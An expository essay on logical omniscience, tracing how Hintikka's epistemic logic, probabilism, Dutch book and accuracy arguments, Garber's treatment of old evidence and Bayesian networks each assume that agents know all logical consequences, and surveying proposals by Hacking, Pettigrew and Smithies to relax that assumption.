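# Logical omniscience in probability, Bayesian networks and game theory, and the cost of dropping it

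## What does it mean to assume that an agent knows every logical consequence?

Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent knows every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it knows. Most formal theories of knowledge, belief and rational choice include this assumption, often implicitly. No person is logically omniscient. Someone can know the axioms of arithmetic and never find out whether a given statement follows from them. Logicians have discussed this mismatch since the 1960s. Economists and computer scientists later took up the problem because it limits what they can learn from their models about agents with little time and memory.

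A logically omniscient reasoner knows "all logical consequences of any hypothesis they entertain". The phrase comes from *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety. The paper gives the example of a box with one chute going in and two coming out. Inside, a Rube Goldberg machine, a needlessly elaborate contraption, carries a ball to one of the two exits. A reasoner who does not know which machine is inside may well be unsure where the ball will come out. A reasoner with the full blueprint may also be unsure, because the machine is too complicated to trace. Standard probability theory allows the first kind of uncertainty but not the second, because it assumes that the reasoner is logically omniscient.

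Doubt about which machine is in the box is empirical uncertainty, because several situations are logically possible and the reasoner does not know which is actual. Any doubt that remains once the reasoner has the blueprint is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. MIRI's *New report* (2015) gives a software example, in which a reasoner knows a programming language and a program but not what the program outputs. In chess, the rules and the position on the board settle whether White can force a win, but for most positions nobody can work out the answer. A poker player has both kinds of uncertainty, since she cannot see her opponent's cards and may also be unable to calculate how often her hand would beat the ones he could hold.

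Suppose a reasoner learns that the box holds one of two equally likely designs, one that sends the ball left and one that sends it right. Her credence (a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1) that the ball will go left should be 0.5. Then she opens the lid and recognises the design. If she is logically omniscient, her credence jumps to 0 or 1, but if she hasn't managed to trace the ball's path, it may well stay near 0.5. Standard probability theory offers no way to judge whether 0.5 is sensible here, because its axioms rule out every value except the correct one, which is either 0 or 1. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* gives a purely mathematical example, in which a credence of roughly 10% seems right for the claim that a digit of pi too remote to compute is a 7.

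### Terms from logic and computation

A possible world is a way for things to be that is consistent and complete, at least for the question at hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) uses the example of Zoe, who wonders whether there is a hen in the yard and whether there is a dog. That gives four worlds: hen and dog, hen only, dog only, and neither. On this approach, a proposition is the set of worlds in which a sentence is true. For "There is a hen", that set contains the hen-and-dog world and the hen-only world.

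One sentence entails another when there is no world in which the first is true and the second is false. Every world where the first is true is then also in the set of worlds where the second is true. For example, "there is a hen" entails "there is a hen or a dog", whose set also contains the world with only a dog. A sentence true in every world, such as "there is a hen or there is not", is valid, and sentences true in exactly the same worlds are logically equivalent.

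Entailment holds whether or not anyone has noticed it. People come to notice it through a proof, which is a finite chain of sentences, each an axiom, a premise or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier sentences. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is an example. An algorithm is a finite list of mechanical steps, such as long division.

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer in every case. The standard example is Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. It is also undecidable whether a sentence in the ordinary logic of "all" and "some" is valid. A machine can list the valid sentences, but if a sentence has not appeared yet, there is no general way to tell whether it ever will.

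Other problems have algorithms that take too long. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. One example is deciding whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to the letters in a formula makes the whole formula true. The obvious method is to try every assignment, but a formula with a hundred letters has more than 10^30 of them. Nobody has found a fast method that works in general, and most computer scientists doubt one exists. An agent that could quickly recognise every valid formula of this simple kind would have such a method, because a formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when its negation is not valid.

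In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that the speed of computation is more than an engineering matter. He says that studying time, memory and other computing resources gives new insight into philosophical problems, including logical omniscience.

### From Hintikka's account of knowledge to omniscience

The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka gave the standard account of knowledge in his book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). On this account, to know something is to have information that rules out every case in which it is false. *Notes to Epistemic Logic* (Rendsvig, Symons and Wang, 2023) quotes him in 1969 and again in 2007 as saying that to credit someone with knowledge is to divide the possible worlds into those compatible with what the person knows and those incompatible with it. An agent therefore knows that p when p is true in every world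 compatible with the agent's information.

Suppose Zoe's yard has a hen and no dog. She can hear the yard but not see it, and the hen always clucks, while a dog would never bark. Two worlds are therefore possible as far as she can tell, one with only a hen and one with a hen and a dog. She knows there is a hen because both worlds contain one, but she does not know whether there is a dog because only one world does. Learning in this model is only ruling out worlds, as Zoe would rule out the one with the dog by looking over the fence.

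Omniscience follows in a few steps.

1. Every world in the model obeys the laws of logic, so a valid sentence is true in all of them.
2. The worlds open to the agent are among these, so a valid sentence is true in every open world. By Hintikka's definition the agent knows it.
3. Suppose the agent knows p, and p entails q. The open worlds all lie inside the set for p, and the set for p lies inside the set for q. The open worlds therefore lie inside the set for q, and the agent knows q.
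4. With several premises the argument is the same. If the agent knows each of them, the open worlds lie in the region where their sets overlap, and if the premises together entail q, that region lies inside the set for q.

So Zoe knows that there is a hen or a dog, and that if there is a dog, there is also a hen. She also knows every valid formula about hens and dogs, including those a million symbols long.

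Logicians who work with axioms instead of worlds reach the same result. Under the rule of generalisation, if something is a theorem, then it is also a theorem that the agent knows it. Under axiom K, an agent who knows "if p then q" and knows p also knows q. So when "if p then q" is a theorem, the agent knows it by generalisation, and if she also knows p, then by K she knows q.

Neither argument depends on which worlds the agent can tell apart. Some other principles do, such as the principle that only truths can be known, which requires that the actual world always be among the open ones. But K, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, holds in every model of this type, and a modeller who wants to keep the framework cannot avoid omniscience by changing what the agent can distinguish. The same is true of belief, which logicians model in the same way with a different set of open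 worlds.

What the argument does need comes out in a puzzle that Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, draws from Hintikka's later work. Four claims cannot all be true:

- an agent knows whatever is true in every world open to it;
- some agents fail to know some consequences of what they know;
- the logical truths are the sentences true in every possible world;
- every world open to an agent is logically possible.

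People plainly don't know every logical consequence of what they know, and Hintikka wanted to keep his definition of knowledge. So he gave up the claim that every world an agent considers possible is logically possible, and allowed some of these worlds to contain hidden contradictions.

### Weaker and stronger forms

Jago lists seven conditions called logical omniscience, three of which are central to later debates. One is that an agent knows all valid sentences. Another is closure under implication, which means that the agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. The third is closure under equivalence, which means that an agent who knows a sentence also knows every other sentence true in the same worlds. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) divides the problem the same way for a logic of ignorance, and treats the solution as a balance between idealisation and the logical abilities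 of the agents in the model.

Agents in Hintikka's models have all of these forms of omniscience together, but an agent could have one without another. A student might memorise every valid sentence but never apply one to a fact. She knows "if there is a hen, there is a hen or a dog", and knows there is a hen, but has not concluded that there is a hen or a dog. Another agent might see through every rewording of a sentence but never draw a weaker conclusion from a stronger one, and so have closure under equivalence without closure under implication. Even closure under equivalence, which seems the mildest of the three, is far beyond any person, because all valid sentences are equivalent to one another and an agent who knows one must therefore know them all.

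Jago calls closure under entailment the strongest condition and derives the rest from it. This works only if the agent can combine premises rather than use them one at a time. Suppose an agent believes whatever it gives a credence above 0.9, and its credence is 0.92 in both p and "if p then q". The axioms of probability allow it a credence of 0.84 in q, in which case it believes both premises but not the conclusion. It is still certain of every valid sentence and believes everything that any one of its beliefs entails. A theory can therefore assume a great deal of logical omniscience without its agents believing everything that their beliefs jointly entail.

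### Description, ideal or convenience

How much this matters depends on what the assumption is for. It is false as a description of real agents, and hardly anyone defends it as one. Hintikka wrote in 1962 that it is "clearly inadmissible" to infer that somebody knows q from the fact that he knows p and p entails q, because he may fail to see the connection. He goes further in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (Hintikka 1989, first published in 1975), where he calls the assumption "obviously mistaken". One argument on the other side is that the conclusion of a valid argument is already contained in its premises, so deduction never yields new information, and someone who knows the premises also knows the conclusion. Jago replies that mathematicians plainly learned something when they saw the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. This reply seems decisive, at least for knowledge in the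 everyday sense.

A more promising defence takes omniscience as an ideal of rationality. On this view, agents miss some consequences of what they know, and they fall short of a standard when they do. Hintikka's 1962 book contains a version of this defence. Suppose a man says that he knows p but not whether q, and someone shows him, by an argument he would accept, that q follows from p. It would be irrational for him to keep saying that he does not know whether q. Hintikka calls the man's original statement indefensible, and the rules of epistemic logic determine which statements are indefensible in this way.

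Roderick Chisholm objected that the word is applied to the wrong thing. If a man has overlooked a consequence of what he knows, the statement that he has overlooked it is true and has nothing wrong with it. Max Hocutt added that any fault is the man's.

Jago's own, deeper objection is that indefensibility does not match the logic if it depends on arguments the agent would accept. Almost everyone accepts that nothing is red all over and green all over at once, but this is not a truth of logic. Some agents would also never accept certain logically valid steps, because the sentences are too long for them to read or because they reject classical logic on principle. Hintikka could repair the definition by replacing "an argument the agent would accept" with "a proof". But then calling an agent's ignorance of q indefensible would only mean that q is provable from what the agent knows, which does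 not explain why the agent ought to know q.

Logical omniscience is also unattainable for any agent that runs on an algorithm, because no algorithm can determine, for every sentence in the logic of "all" and "some", whether it is valid, even with unlimited time. A defender can fairly answer that ideals need not be attainable, and that people judge their arithmetic against a calculator's without expecting to match it. But every finite agent falls short of this ideal, and the ideal alone does not rank them. A useful theory of rationality should rank the engineer who has traced half the ball's path through the box above the one who guessed, though neither is omniscient.

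Omniscience can also be a modelling convenience, with no suggestion that agents are or should be omniscient. The letter K then stands for what is implicit in an agent's information, whether or not the agent could state it. For example, a designer of computer networks may ask whether the messages a processor has received are enough to establish that another processor is still running, regardless of how long the first processor would take to work that out. Game theorists likewise deliberately model players as hyper-rational. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, grant that logical omniscience is "certainly not always an issue", but add that it is one in many applications.

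Cryptography shows a limit of assuming logical omniscience for convenience. The number 8,633 is 89 times 97, and anyone who knows the number implicitly has all the information needed to find its factors. The same holds for the public keys of the encryption scheme RSA, which are hundreds of digits long. In Hintikka's models, an eavesdropper who knows the public key therefore knows the factors and can read every message, so the models omit the difficulty of factoring that makes RSA secure. Human fallibility alone is no objection to assuming omniscience for convenience, but the assumption is a problem when the outcome under study depends on a computation that the agent has not done.

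### The claim about three tools and two problems

Soares and Fallenstein make this last kind of complaint in their agenda, and they also call for a better ideal. They hold that almost all practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty, and they want to know what it would mean for such reasoning to be reliable. They close their discussion by claiming that game theory, standard probability theory and Bayesian networks (diagrams that record which variables depend directly on which) "all assume that reasoners are logically omniscient". They add that a theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty "seems necessary" to formalise the problem of naturalised induction and to arrive at a satisfactory theory of counterfactual reasoning.

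Naturalised induction is learning about a world by an agent that is part of that world and runs on its physics. In the older theory of induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, the agent is outside the world. The agent receives one bit at a time from an environment that could be any computer program, and it predicts the next bit. Soares and Fallenstein think that for an agent inside the environment, the problem is "inherently" one of logical uncertainty. An agent uses counterfactual reasoning when it compares its options. A deterministic agent in a deterministic world will take exactly one action, so to weigh the others it has to ask what would happen if a fixed computation had a different output. Soares and Fallenstein call this the problem of logical counterfactuals.

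The agenda hedges its claim about the problems but not its claim about the tools, and the two claims need different tests. A tool's theorems may require omniscience, or its users may simply be in the habit of reading it that way, in which case "assume" is too strong. "Necessary" is a strong word even when qualified by "seems", since one adequate formal statement of either problem with a logically omniscient agent would refute the claim for that problem. The agenda's argument about counterfactuals also has a gap. An agent may be unsure which output a computation has and still have no idea what would follow if the output were different, so a complete theory of logical uncertainty might not solve the problem of counterfactuals.

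## Where does probability theory make the assumption?

Probability theory rests on three axioms about a function P that gives a number to each proposition. Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, takes this informal version from the philosopher David Christensen:

1. P(A) is never less than 0.
2. If A is a necessary truth, P(A) = 1.
3. If A and B cannot both be true, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

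The mathematical axioms of probability apply to lengths and areas as well as to beliefs. They become a theory of rational belief only when combined with probabilism, the claim that a rational person's credences obey them. A person whose credences obey the axioms is called coherent.

If "necessary truth" means logical truth, the second axiom requires a coherent person to have credence 1 in every logical truth, however long. The third axiom also makes a logical demand, though a less obvious one, because it applies whenever A and B exclude each other, whether or not the person has noticed.

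Together the axioms also cover logical consequences. Suppose A entails B.

- A and not-B cannot both be true, so P(A or not-B) = P(A) + P(not-B).
- No probability is greater than 1, so P(A) + P(not-B) is at most 1.
- P(not-B) equals 1 − P(B), so P(A) is at most P(B).

A coherent person is therefore at least as confident of anything that follows from a claim as of the claim itself, and equally confident of logically equivalent claims. When a conclusion depends on several premises, the doubts about each can add up, so a person with credence 0.92 in each of two premises can have credence as low as 0.84 in the conclusion.

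Omniscience also affects how people learn from evidence. Bayes's theorem gives the credence that a person should have in a hypothesis h after learning evidence e:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

The likelihood, P(e | h), is the probability of the evidence e if the hypothesis h is true. It is 1 when h entails e and 0 when h entails that e is false. To use Bayes' theorem, a person has to know what the hypothesis implies about the evidence.

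In many problems this is easy. Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads is either 0.5 or 0.8, with equal probability. After 14 heads in 20 tosses, a short calculation gives a credence of about 0.75 that the chance is 0.8. Bayesian methods first worked well on problems like this one, where assuming omniscience is harmless.

But suppose the box holds a Rube Goldberg machine built to one of two designs, one of which sends the ball left and the other right. The reasoner knows this and has both blueprints, but she cannot trace either. The ball comes out on the left. A logically omniscient reasoner would know which machine is inside. This reasoner does not know which design gives that result a likelihood of 1 and which gives it 0, so her uncertainty about logic stops her from learning anything about an empirical fact, namely which machine is inside.

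### Which truths are necessary?

How much a coherent person has to know depends on what "necessary truth" means. A probability function assigns numbers to sets of points, and a necessary truth is one that holds at every point. Smithies compares three accounts of what the points are.

If the possibilities are logical ones, a coherent person is certain of all logical truths. Smithies thinks this requirement may be too narrow, because logicians usually don't count arithmetic as part of logic, and it would be odd for rationality to require certainty about logic but not arithmetic.

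If the points are metaphysical possibilities, meaning ways the world could really have been, the requirement is far too broad. Many philosophers hold that water could not have been anything but H2O, so a coherent person would have been certain of this before anyone had done the chemistry. It is also metaphysically necessary, for any truth p, that p is *actually* the case, so a coherent person would have to know everything about the actual world.

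David Chalmers proposes that the points are the possibilities that ideal reasoning could not conclusively rule out without using experience. A coherent person would then be certain of arithmetic as well as logic, but not of chemistry.

The axioms do not settle which account is right. Soares and Fallenstein claim that standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience. Their claim is therefore correct for probabilism as philosophers usually understand it, but too strong for the mathematics, which works with any set of points.

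### Savage's digit of pi

The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the main architects of the theory of personal probability, raised the problem himself in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). His example, which Hacking quotes at the start of *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1988, first published in 1967), is a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. A bet that pays $10 if the digit is a 7 seems to be worth about $1, but coherence allows only two prices, $0 and $10. The person therefore has to compute the digit first, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether trying to do so would lead to paradox.

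Hacking replied that the problem is entirely general, since it concerns logical consequence as much as logical truth. He distinguished three cases.

- **A known but costly algorithm.** Savage's digit is an example. Anyone can look up a method for computing pi, but using it may not be worthwhile.
- **No known algorithm.** It may be that nobody knows a method for finding out whether the hypothesis follows from the evidence, or that the person who has to decide does not know it. A student who has never heard of truth tables is in the latter position.
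- **No algorithm at all.** For some classes of question, such as validity in the logic of "all" and "some", no method gives the right answer every time.

A theory that only subtracted a penalty for computation would handle problems whose known algorithm needs a lot of computation. It would be much less useful to someone who knows of no algorithm, because she has no penalty to subtract and cannot tell how long finding a method would take. When no algorithm exists, even unlimited time and money would not make her omniscient, and no computable agent can have coherent credences over the whole of arithmetic.

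### The arguments from betting and accuracy

Since the requirement is so strong, one might expect Bayesians simply to drop it. They have two main arguments for keeping it.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti devised the Dutch book argument, which treats credences as betting prices. Someone with credence 0.70 in a claim should regard $0.70 as the fair price of a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true, and should be willing to buy the bet for less or sell it for more. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable by her own credences but together lose her money in every possible case. De Finetti proved that people are open to a Dutch book if and only if their credences break the probability axioms. If it is irrational to be open to a sure loss, then it is irrational to have credences that break the axioms.

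Suppose a student who has just learned to draw truth tables has to say whether Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, is a logical truth. The arrow means "if … then", and a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If p is true, the whole formula is true because its second part is p. If p is false, then p → q is true, so (p → q) → p is false, and the whole formula is again true. Peirce's law is therefore true in every logically possible world.

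The student has not worked this out and has a credence of 0.70 in the law. She sells a $1 bet on it for $0.70. The law is true in every logically possible world, so she pays out $1 and loses $0.30, which makes the single bet a Dutch book. But she has not yet ruled out a world in which the law is false, and in that world she keeps the $0.70. The bet is fair by her own credences, because a 0.7 chance of losing $0.30 balances a 0.3 chance of gaining $0.70.

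The accuracy argument, which the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998, scores credences by their distance from the truth and does not involve money. One common score is the square of the difference between the credence and the truth value, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better. Peirce's law is true in every logically possible world, so the student's credence of 0.70 scores 0.09 in all of them, and a credence of 1 would score 0. According to the argument, it is irrational to hold credences when others are sure to be more accurate.

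The squared distance is strictly proper, which means that someone with a credence of 0.70 expects that number to score better than any other. Later theorems extend the argument to every continuous, strictly proper score. In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci (2018) calls the accuracy argument very popular. But in the world where Peirce's law is false, the student's credence of 0.70 would score 0.49 and certainty would get a worse score of 1, so certainty is not more accurate in every world open to her.

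### Worlds that a person has not ruled out

The Dutch book and accuracy arguments both compare what happens across a set of worlds, and they lead to omniscience only if all the worlds in the set are logically possible. Hacking replied to the Dutch book argument that the set should be the personally possible worlds, those that the person has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has developed this proposal in detail and applies it to the accuracy argument as well.

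Pettigrew argues for counting the worlds that a person has left open by first considering sets of worlds that are plainly wrong. If only the actual world counted, it would be irrational to turn down a lottery ticket that went on to win. Counting all the metaphysically possible worlds does not fully solve the problem. If water is necessarily H2O, someone in 1700 who bet that water was an element was bound to lose, but she had no way of knowing it. In both cases, the person cannot tell from her position that she is choosing the worse option, and neither can someone who has not had the time or training to find a proof. But a person has no such excuse for choosing an option that is worse in every world she has left open.

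The result is a weaker norm that Pettigrew calls Personal Probabilism. Each world gives every claim a truth value of 1 or 0, and the norm requires a person's credences to be a weighted average of the truth values in her personally possible worlds. When her personally possible worlds are exactly the logically possible ones, the norm is the same as ordinary probabilism.

Suppose a person has credences in three sentences, A, B and C. C is the sentence "A or B", but she has not yet examined its structure.

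| What she has learned | Worlds still open | What her credences must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the sentences are related | All eight combinations of true and false | Any numbers from 0 to 1 are allowed |
| C is "A or B" | Four: both A and B are true, only A, only B, neither | C is at least as high as A and as B, and no higher than their sum |
| A and B also cannot both be true | Three: only A is true, only B, neither | C equals A plus B |

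She may start with a credence of 0.60 in A and 0.50 in C. If she buys a $1 bet on A for $0.60 and sells a $1 bet on C for $0.50, she is down $0.10, but she still considers it possible that A is true and C is false, in which case she would make a net gain of $0.90. Once she sees that C is "A or B", she rules out that possibility. She loses at least $0.10 in every other case, so she has to change her credences. As she learns more logic, her credences have to meet more of the requirements of ordinary probabilism.

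She can learn in this way without becoming certain of a sentence that she already had a credence in. Here she had no credence in "C is the same as A or B" and stopped considering four of the worlds. To update, she gives each open world a weight that fits her present credences, removes the worlds she has ruled out, and scales up the remaining weights until they add to 1. Pettigrew shows that any other plan for updating would expose her to a Dutch book over time.

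In one of his examples, she has already learned what C is, and her credences are 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C. The only weights that fit are 2/12 for the world where A and B are both true, 1/12 for only A, 6/12 for only B and 3/12 for neither. If she then learns that A and B cannot both be true, she removes the 2/12 and divides the remaining weights by their sum, 10/12. Her credences become 0.1 in A, 0.6 in B and 0.7 in C.

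Many different weights often fit the same credences. Suppose she starts with a credence of 0.5 in each of the three sentences and all eight worlds open. She might put half the weight on the world where all three are true and half on the world where all are false. Learning that C is "A or B" then leaves every credence at 0.5. If she instead weights the eight worlds equally, her credence in C rises to 0.75. The norm allows both weightings, so she may have to choose among several answers to what she should now think, whereas ordinary conditioning gives her only one.

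Pettigrew also leaves open how people rule out worlds. This keeps the framework general, but nobody can use it to predict which logical truths a given person will miss. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is doubtful about how much better a general theory can do. He writes on his blog that standard Bayesianism assumes that "everything is instantly accessible". Ideally, a more realistic model would drop this assumption without relying on details of how the agent's mind works, but he does not find it obvious that any model can.

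Dogramaci worries instead that norms of this type are empty. For any proposition, there may be someone who can't rule out that it is false, so there seems to be nothing rationality requires people to be certain of. Pettigrew answers that the requirement varies from person to person but is still a requirement. He has proved and taught the law that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p" many times, so he has ruled out every world where it fails and ought to be certain of it. If some lapse left him with a credence of 0.5 in the law, he would be irrational.

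Pettigrew's answer to another objection is less convincing. The norm requires a person to be certain of any claim that is true in all her personally possible worlds, but she might not have noticed that a claim is true in all of them. Pettigrew says this cannot happen, because her own thinking ruled out the worlds where the claim is false. But she may have ruled them out in stages. Suppose that on Monday a mathematician proves that a conjecture is true if a certain whole number is even, and on Tuesday that it is true if the number is odd. She has now ruled out every world where the conjecture is false, but she might not have put the two results together. The theory therefore retains a small amount of omniscience, because it assumes that people combine everything they have separately worked out.

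### When is ignorance of logic irrational?

If people may leave open any world they haven't ruled out, they can seemingly avoid all criticism by never thinking. Hacking answered this problem with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967.

Good's theorem compares making a decision now with making it after learning something. If the information is free and a person will update on it properly, the expected value of deciding later, calculated from her present credences, is at least as high as that of deciding now. It is higher if there is some chance that the information would change her choice. Information is worth buying when its price is less than the expected gain.

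Suppose the student with credence 0.70 in Peirce's law can win $10 by saying correctly whether it is a logical truth. If she answers straight away, she says yes and expects to win $7. If she completes the truth table first, she expects to win $10. The reasoning is worth $3 to her, so skipping it is irrational if the effort matters less to her than $3. Skipping it would be even less reasonable for her lecturer, who can see the answer almost at once.

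The same rule gives a sensible answer to Savage's question. If the prize for naming a remote digit of pi is $10, a guess is worth about $1 and knowing the digit is worth $10, so computing it is rational only if it costs less than $9. Pettigrew adds a version that measures the gain in accuracy instead of money. The student expects her current credence of 0.70 to score 0.21, and expects to score 0 once she has finished the truth table. To decide how much effort this improvement is worth, she needs an exchange rate between accuracy and effort.

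An advantage of the rule is that nobody has to draw a line between obvious and subtle contradictions, since cost and benefit vary by degrees and from person to person. But it works best for the first of Hacking's cases, where the student knows that her truth table has four rows and can estimate the work involved. Someone looking for a proof where no algorithm is known has only a vague idea of the cost, and improving the estimate itself takes thought. Theories of the cost of thinking have to stop this regress somewhere. Also, weights that fit a person's credences equally well can give different values for the same information. Pettigrew's solution is that the person is clearly obliged to reason when the gain exceeds the cost whichever of these weights are used.

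He accepts logical omniscience for one kind of agent, one with no limits on computation, processing or storage. Such an agent can get logical information without spending time or effort. It always expects to become more accurate by settling a logical question it is unsure about, so it ought to settle all of them. Collecting evidence about the world still takes time and effort, so the agent need not know every empirical fact.

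### Omniscience as an ideal

Dogramaci reports another popular view among Bayesians, that omniscience is a correct requirement for the ideally rational person. Smithies defends this view in detail. He has to explain why rationality should require omniscience about logic but not about everything else. The philosopher Richard Foley objected in 1993 that knowing every empirical fact is as much an ideal as knowing every logical one. If falling short of an ideal were enough to make someone irrational, it would be irrational not to know every empirical fact, and nobody believes that.

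Smithies replies with a thought experiment about a deceiving demon. If the demon fools someone's senses, she can still be perfectly rational, even though nearly all her beliefs about her surroundings are false. But if the demon makes contradictions seem true to her, and she believes them, it has damaged her rationality.

He also uses an example of Christensen's. Kelly knows that a grizzly cub is close by and that being near one is dangerous, but she fails to conclude that she is in danger. Cherry knows that bear cubs are dangerous to be near but does not know that Kelly is near one. Only Kelly's thinking is defective. According to Christensen, good thinking involves respecting logical relations like the one Kelly missed, and an agent who always respected them would be logically omniscient, whereas no similar feature of good thinking would make an agent omniscient about empirical facts.

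The bear example shows that logical oversights can be irrational, but it does not favour omniscience over Pettigrew's account. Pettigrew also counts Kelly as irrational, because the inference would take her a second and might save her life. The accounts differ over hard cases. In another of Christensen's examples, he has checked the proof of a fairly complex theorem several times and is extremely confident of it, but it would still seem foolish to bet his house against a nickel that the proof is correct. Smithies agrees that the bet would be foolish by ordinary standards, which take human limitations into account, but says that by ideal standards Christensen should take it and win the nickel.

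This is because Smithies thinks that logical facts themselves justify belief in them. He holds that everyone has justification for being certain of every logical truth, even those nobody has proved, and that a proof only enables people to use the justification they already have. He accepts that no human could meet the requirement, but points out that people with severe delusions are still irrational even though they cannot meet the ordinary requirements of rationality.

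An ideal is more useful if people can tell when they are getting closer to it. Smithies considers someone with a list of 50 theorems and 50 negations of theorems, all so complicated that she can do no better than chance at telling them apart. The ideal credences are 1 for each theorem and 0 for each negation, but the reasonable credence for her is 0.5 in each. If she guessed confidently and happened to be right, she would have the ideal credences but be unreasonable. Smithies concludes that approaching the ideal means reasoning better, not just having credences closer to the ideal ones. This seems right, but it weakens the case that the axioms provide the standard, because they apply only to credences. A measure of how far credences depart from coherence would not by itself distinguish good reasoning from a lucky guess.

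Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, denies that omniscience is even an ideal, arguing that it can conflict with the requirement to proportion belief to evidence. Suppose an agent's logical reasoning never goes wrong, but she receives strong evidence that it has, such as a doctor telling her that she has taken a drug that ruins people's judgement. It would be dogmatic for her to remain certain of every theorem, even though she is right about all of them. On Smithies's account, such evidence can stop her from using her justification but cannot take it away. Skipper objects that this leads to irrational judgements about oneself.

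If Skipper is right, his argument also limits Pettigrew's conclusion about ideal agents. Good's theorem assumes that a person who learns something becomes certain of it. An agent with unlimited computing power but good reason to distrust its own results would not be entitled to that certainty, so omniscience would be required only of agents who have no reason to doubt their own reasoning.

### The problem of old evidence

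Logical omniscience also causes a problem in the philosophy of science. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly with each orbit, and astronomers had known since 1859 that Newton's theory did not account for all of this shift. In 1915 Einstein calculated that general relativity did. Physicists regarded this as strong support for the theory, although the evidence was more than fifty years old.

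Clark Glymour pointed out in his 1980 book *Theory and Evidence* that Bayesians cannot easily explain this. The movement of Mercury's orbit, e, was already well known in 1915, so P(e) was 1 or close to it. When P(e) is 1, P(e | h) is also 1, and Bayes's theorem reduces to P(h | e) = P(h), so the evidence does not change credence in the theory.

Daniel Garber proposed in 1983 that the discovery that general relativity implies the movement raised confidence in the theory. A logically omniscient physicist would have known of the implication as soon as the theory was written down. Richard Jeffrey's essay *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, in the same volume, accordingly describes the problem as one of "new explanation of common knowledge".

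In Garber's model, "h implies e" is an extra sentence, which can be called I, and a person can have any credence in it. He adds a rule that connects I with its meaning, which is that h and I cannot both be true if e is false. Suppose a physicist is certain of e and divides her credence like this:

| | I is true | I is false |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Her credence in the theory is 0.3. When she learns I, only the left-hand column remains, and her credence rises to 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

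The extra sentence is essential. In a simpler model that Pettigrew considers, learning that h implies e only removes the world where h is true and e is false. A physicist who is certain of e already gives that world a credence of 0, so removing it changes nothing. But Pettigrew also argues that adding sentences is not enough, because a person may have a credence in I before she understands what it means. To understand I, she has to rule out the world where h and I are true and e is false, and none of her original sentences expresses exactly that.

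Garber's model allows the discovery to support the theory but does not guarantee that it will. If the physicist's credences had been 0.1 and 0.2 in the top row and 0.3 and 0.4 in the bottom row, her credence in the theory would again have started at 0.3, but learning I would have lowered it to 0.25. The discovery raises her credence in h only if she already thought that I was more likely if h was true than if h was false. Someone who uses the model therefore still has to explain why scientists should think so.

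The main objection is that the model concerns the moment of discovery, whereas Mercury's orbit is still evidence for general relativity today. Every physicist now knows both e and I, and neither can raise a credence once it is certain. A student who learns the theory and its prediction in the same lecture may never have had a credence in the theory while unsure of I, but she can still cite Mercury as evidence. Garber's model explains how confidence could have risen in 1915, but not why the orbit is evidence for someone who has always known the connection.

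Garber's physicist also remains omniscient about part of logic. She may be unsure whether general relativity implies the movement of Mercury's orbit, but her credences obey the probability axioms over all the sentences in the model, including I. She is therefore certain of every truth that depends only on "and", "or", "not" and "if", including Peirce's law and formulas with truth tables too long for anyone to write down.

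## Where do Bayesian networks make the assumption?

Garber's physicist divides her credence among the four combinations of two sentences. Each further sentence doubles the number of combinations, so with thirty sentences she would need more than a billion numbers. A Bayesian network can often represent the same credences with far fewer. It consists of a diagram of direct dependencies between variables and a table of probabilities for each variable. Pearl and Russell, in *Bayesian Networks*, trace such models back to the geneticist Sewall Wright. Researchers began developing the modern version in the late 1970s to model how readers combine what they expect a text to mean with what they see on the page.

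In the diagram, an arrow runs from one variable to another that depends on it directly. The variables with arrows pointing to a variable are its parents, and those that can be reached from it by following arrows are its descendants. No route along the arrows may lead back to where it started. Each variable's table gives its probability for every combination of its parents' values. Here is a small network for a commuter:

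| Variable | Parents | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Storm overnight | None | 0.2 |
| Power cut | Storm | 0.5 after a storm, 0.1 otherwise |
| Flooded road | Storm | 0.4 after a storm, 0.04 otherwise |
| Late for work | Power cut, flooded road | 0.9 with both, 0.6 with only a power cut, 0.7 with only a flood, 0.1 with neither |

The network also relies on the Markov condition, the rule that a variable is independent of its non-descendants given the values of its parents. Suppose the commuter wakes up to a power cut. Her credence in a storm rises from 0.2 to about 0.56, so her credence in a flooded road rises from 0.112 to 0.24. But if she already knows there was a storm, her credence in a flood is 0.4 whether or not the power is out.

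The condition makes it possible to calculate the probability of any complete combination by multiplying one entry from each table:

P(storm, cut, flood, late) = P(storm) × P(cut | storm) × P(flood | storm) × P(late | cut, flood)

The commuter's network needs nine numbers, whereas a full list of combinations needs fifteen. The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. If thirty yes-or-no variables have at most two parents each, 120 numbers are enough. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* describes this as a reduction from exponential to linear growth in many interesting cases.

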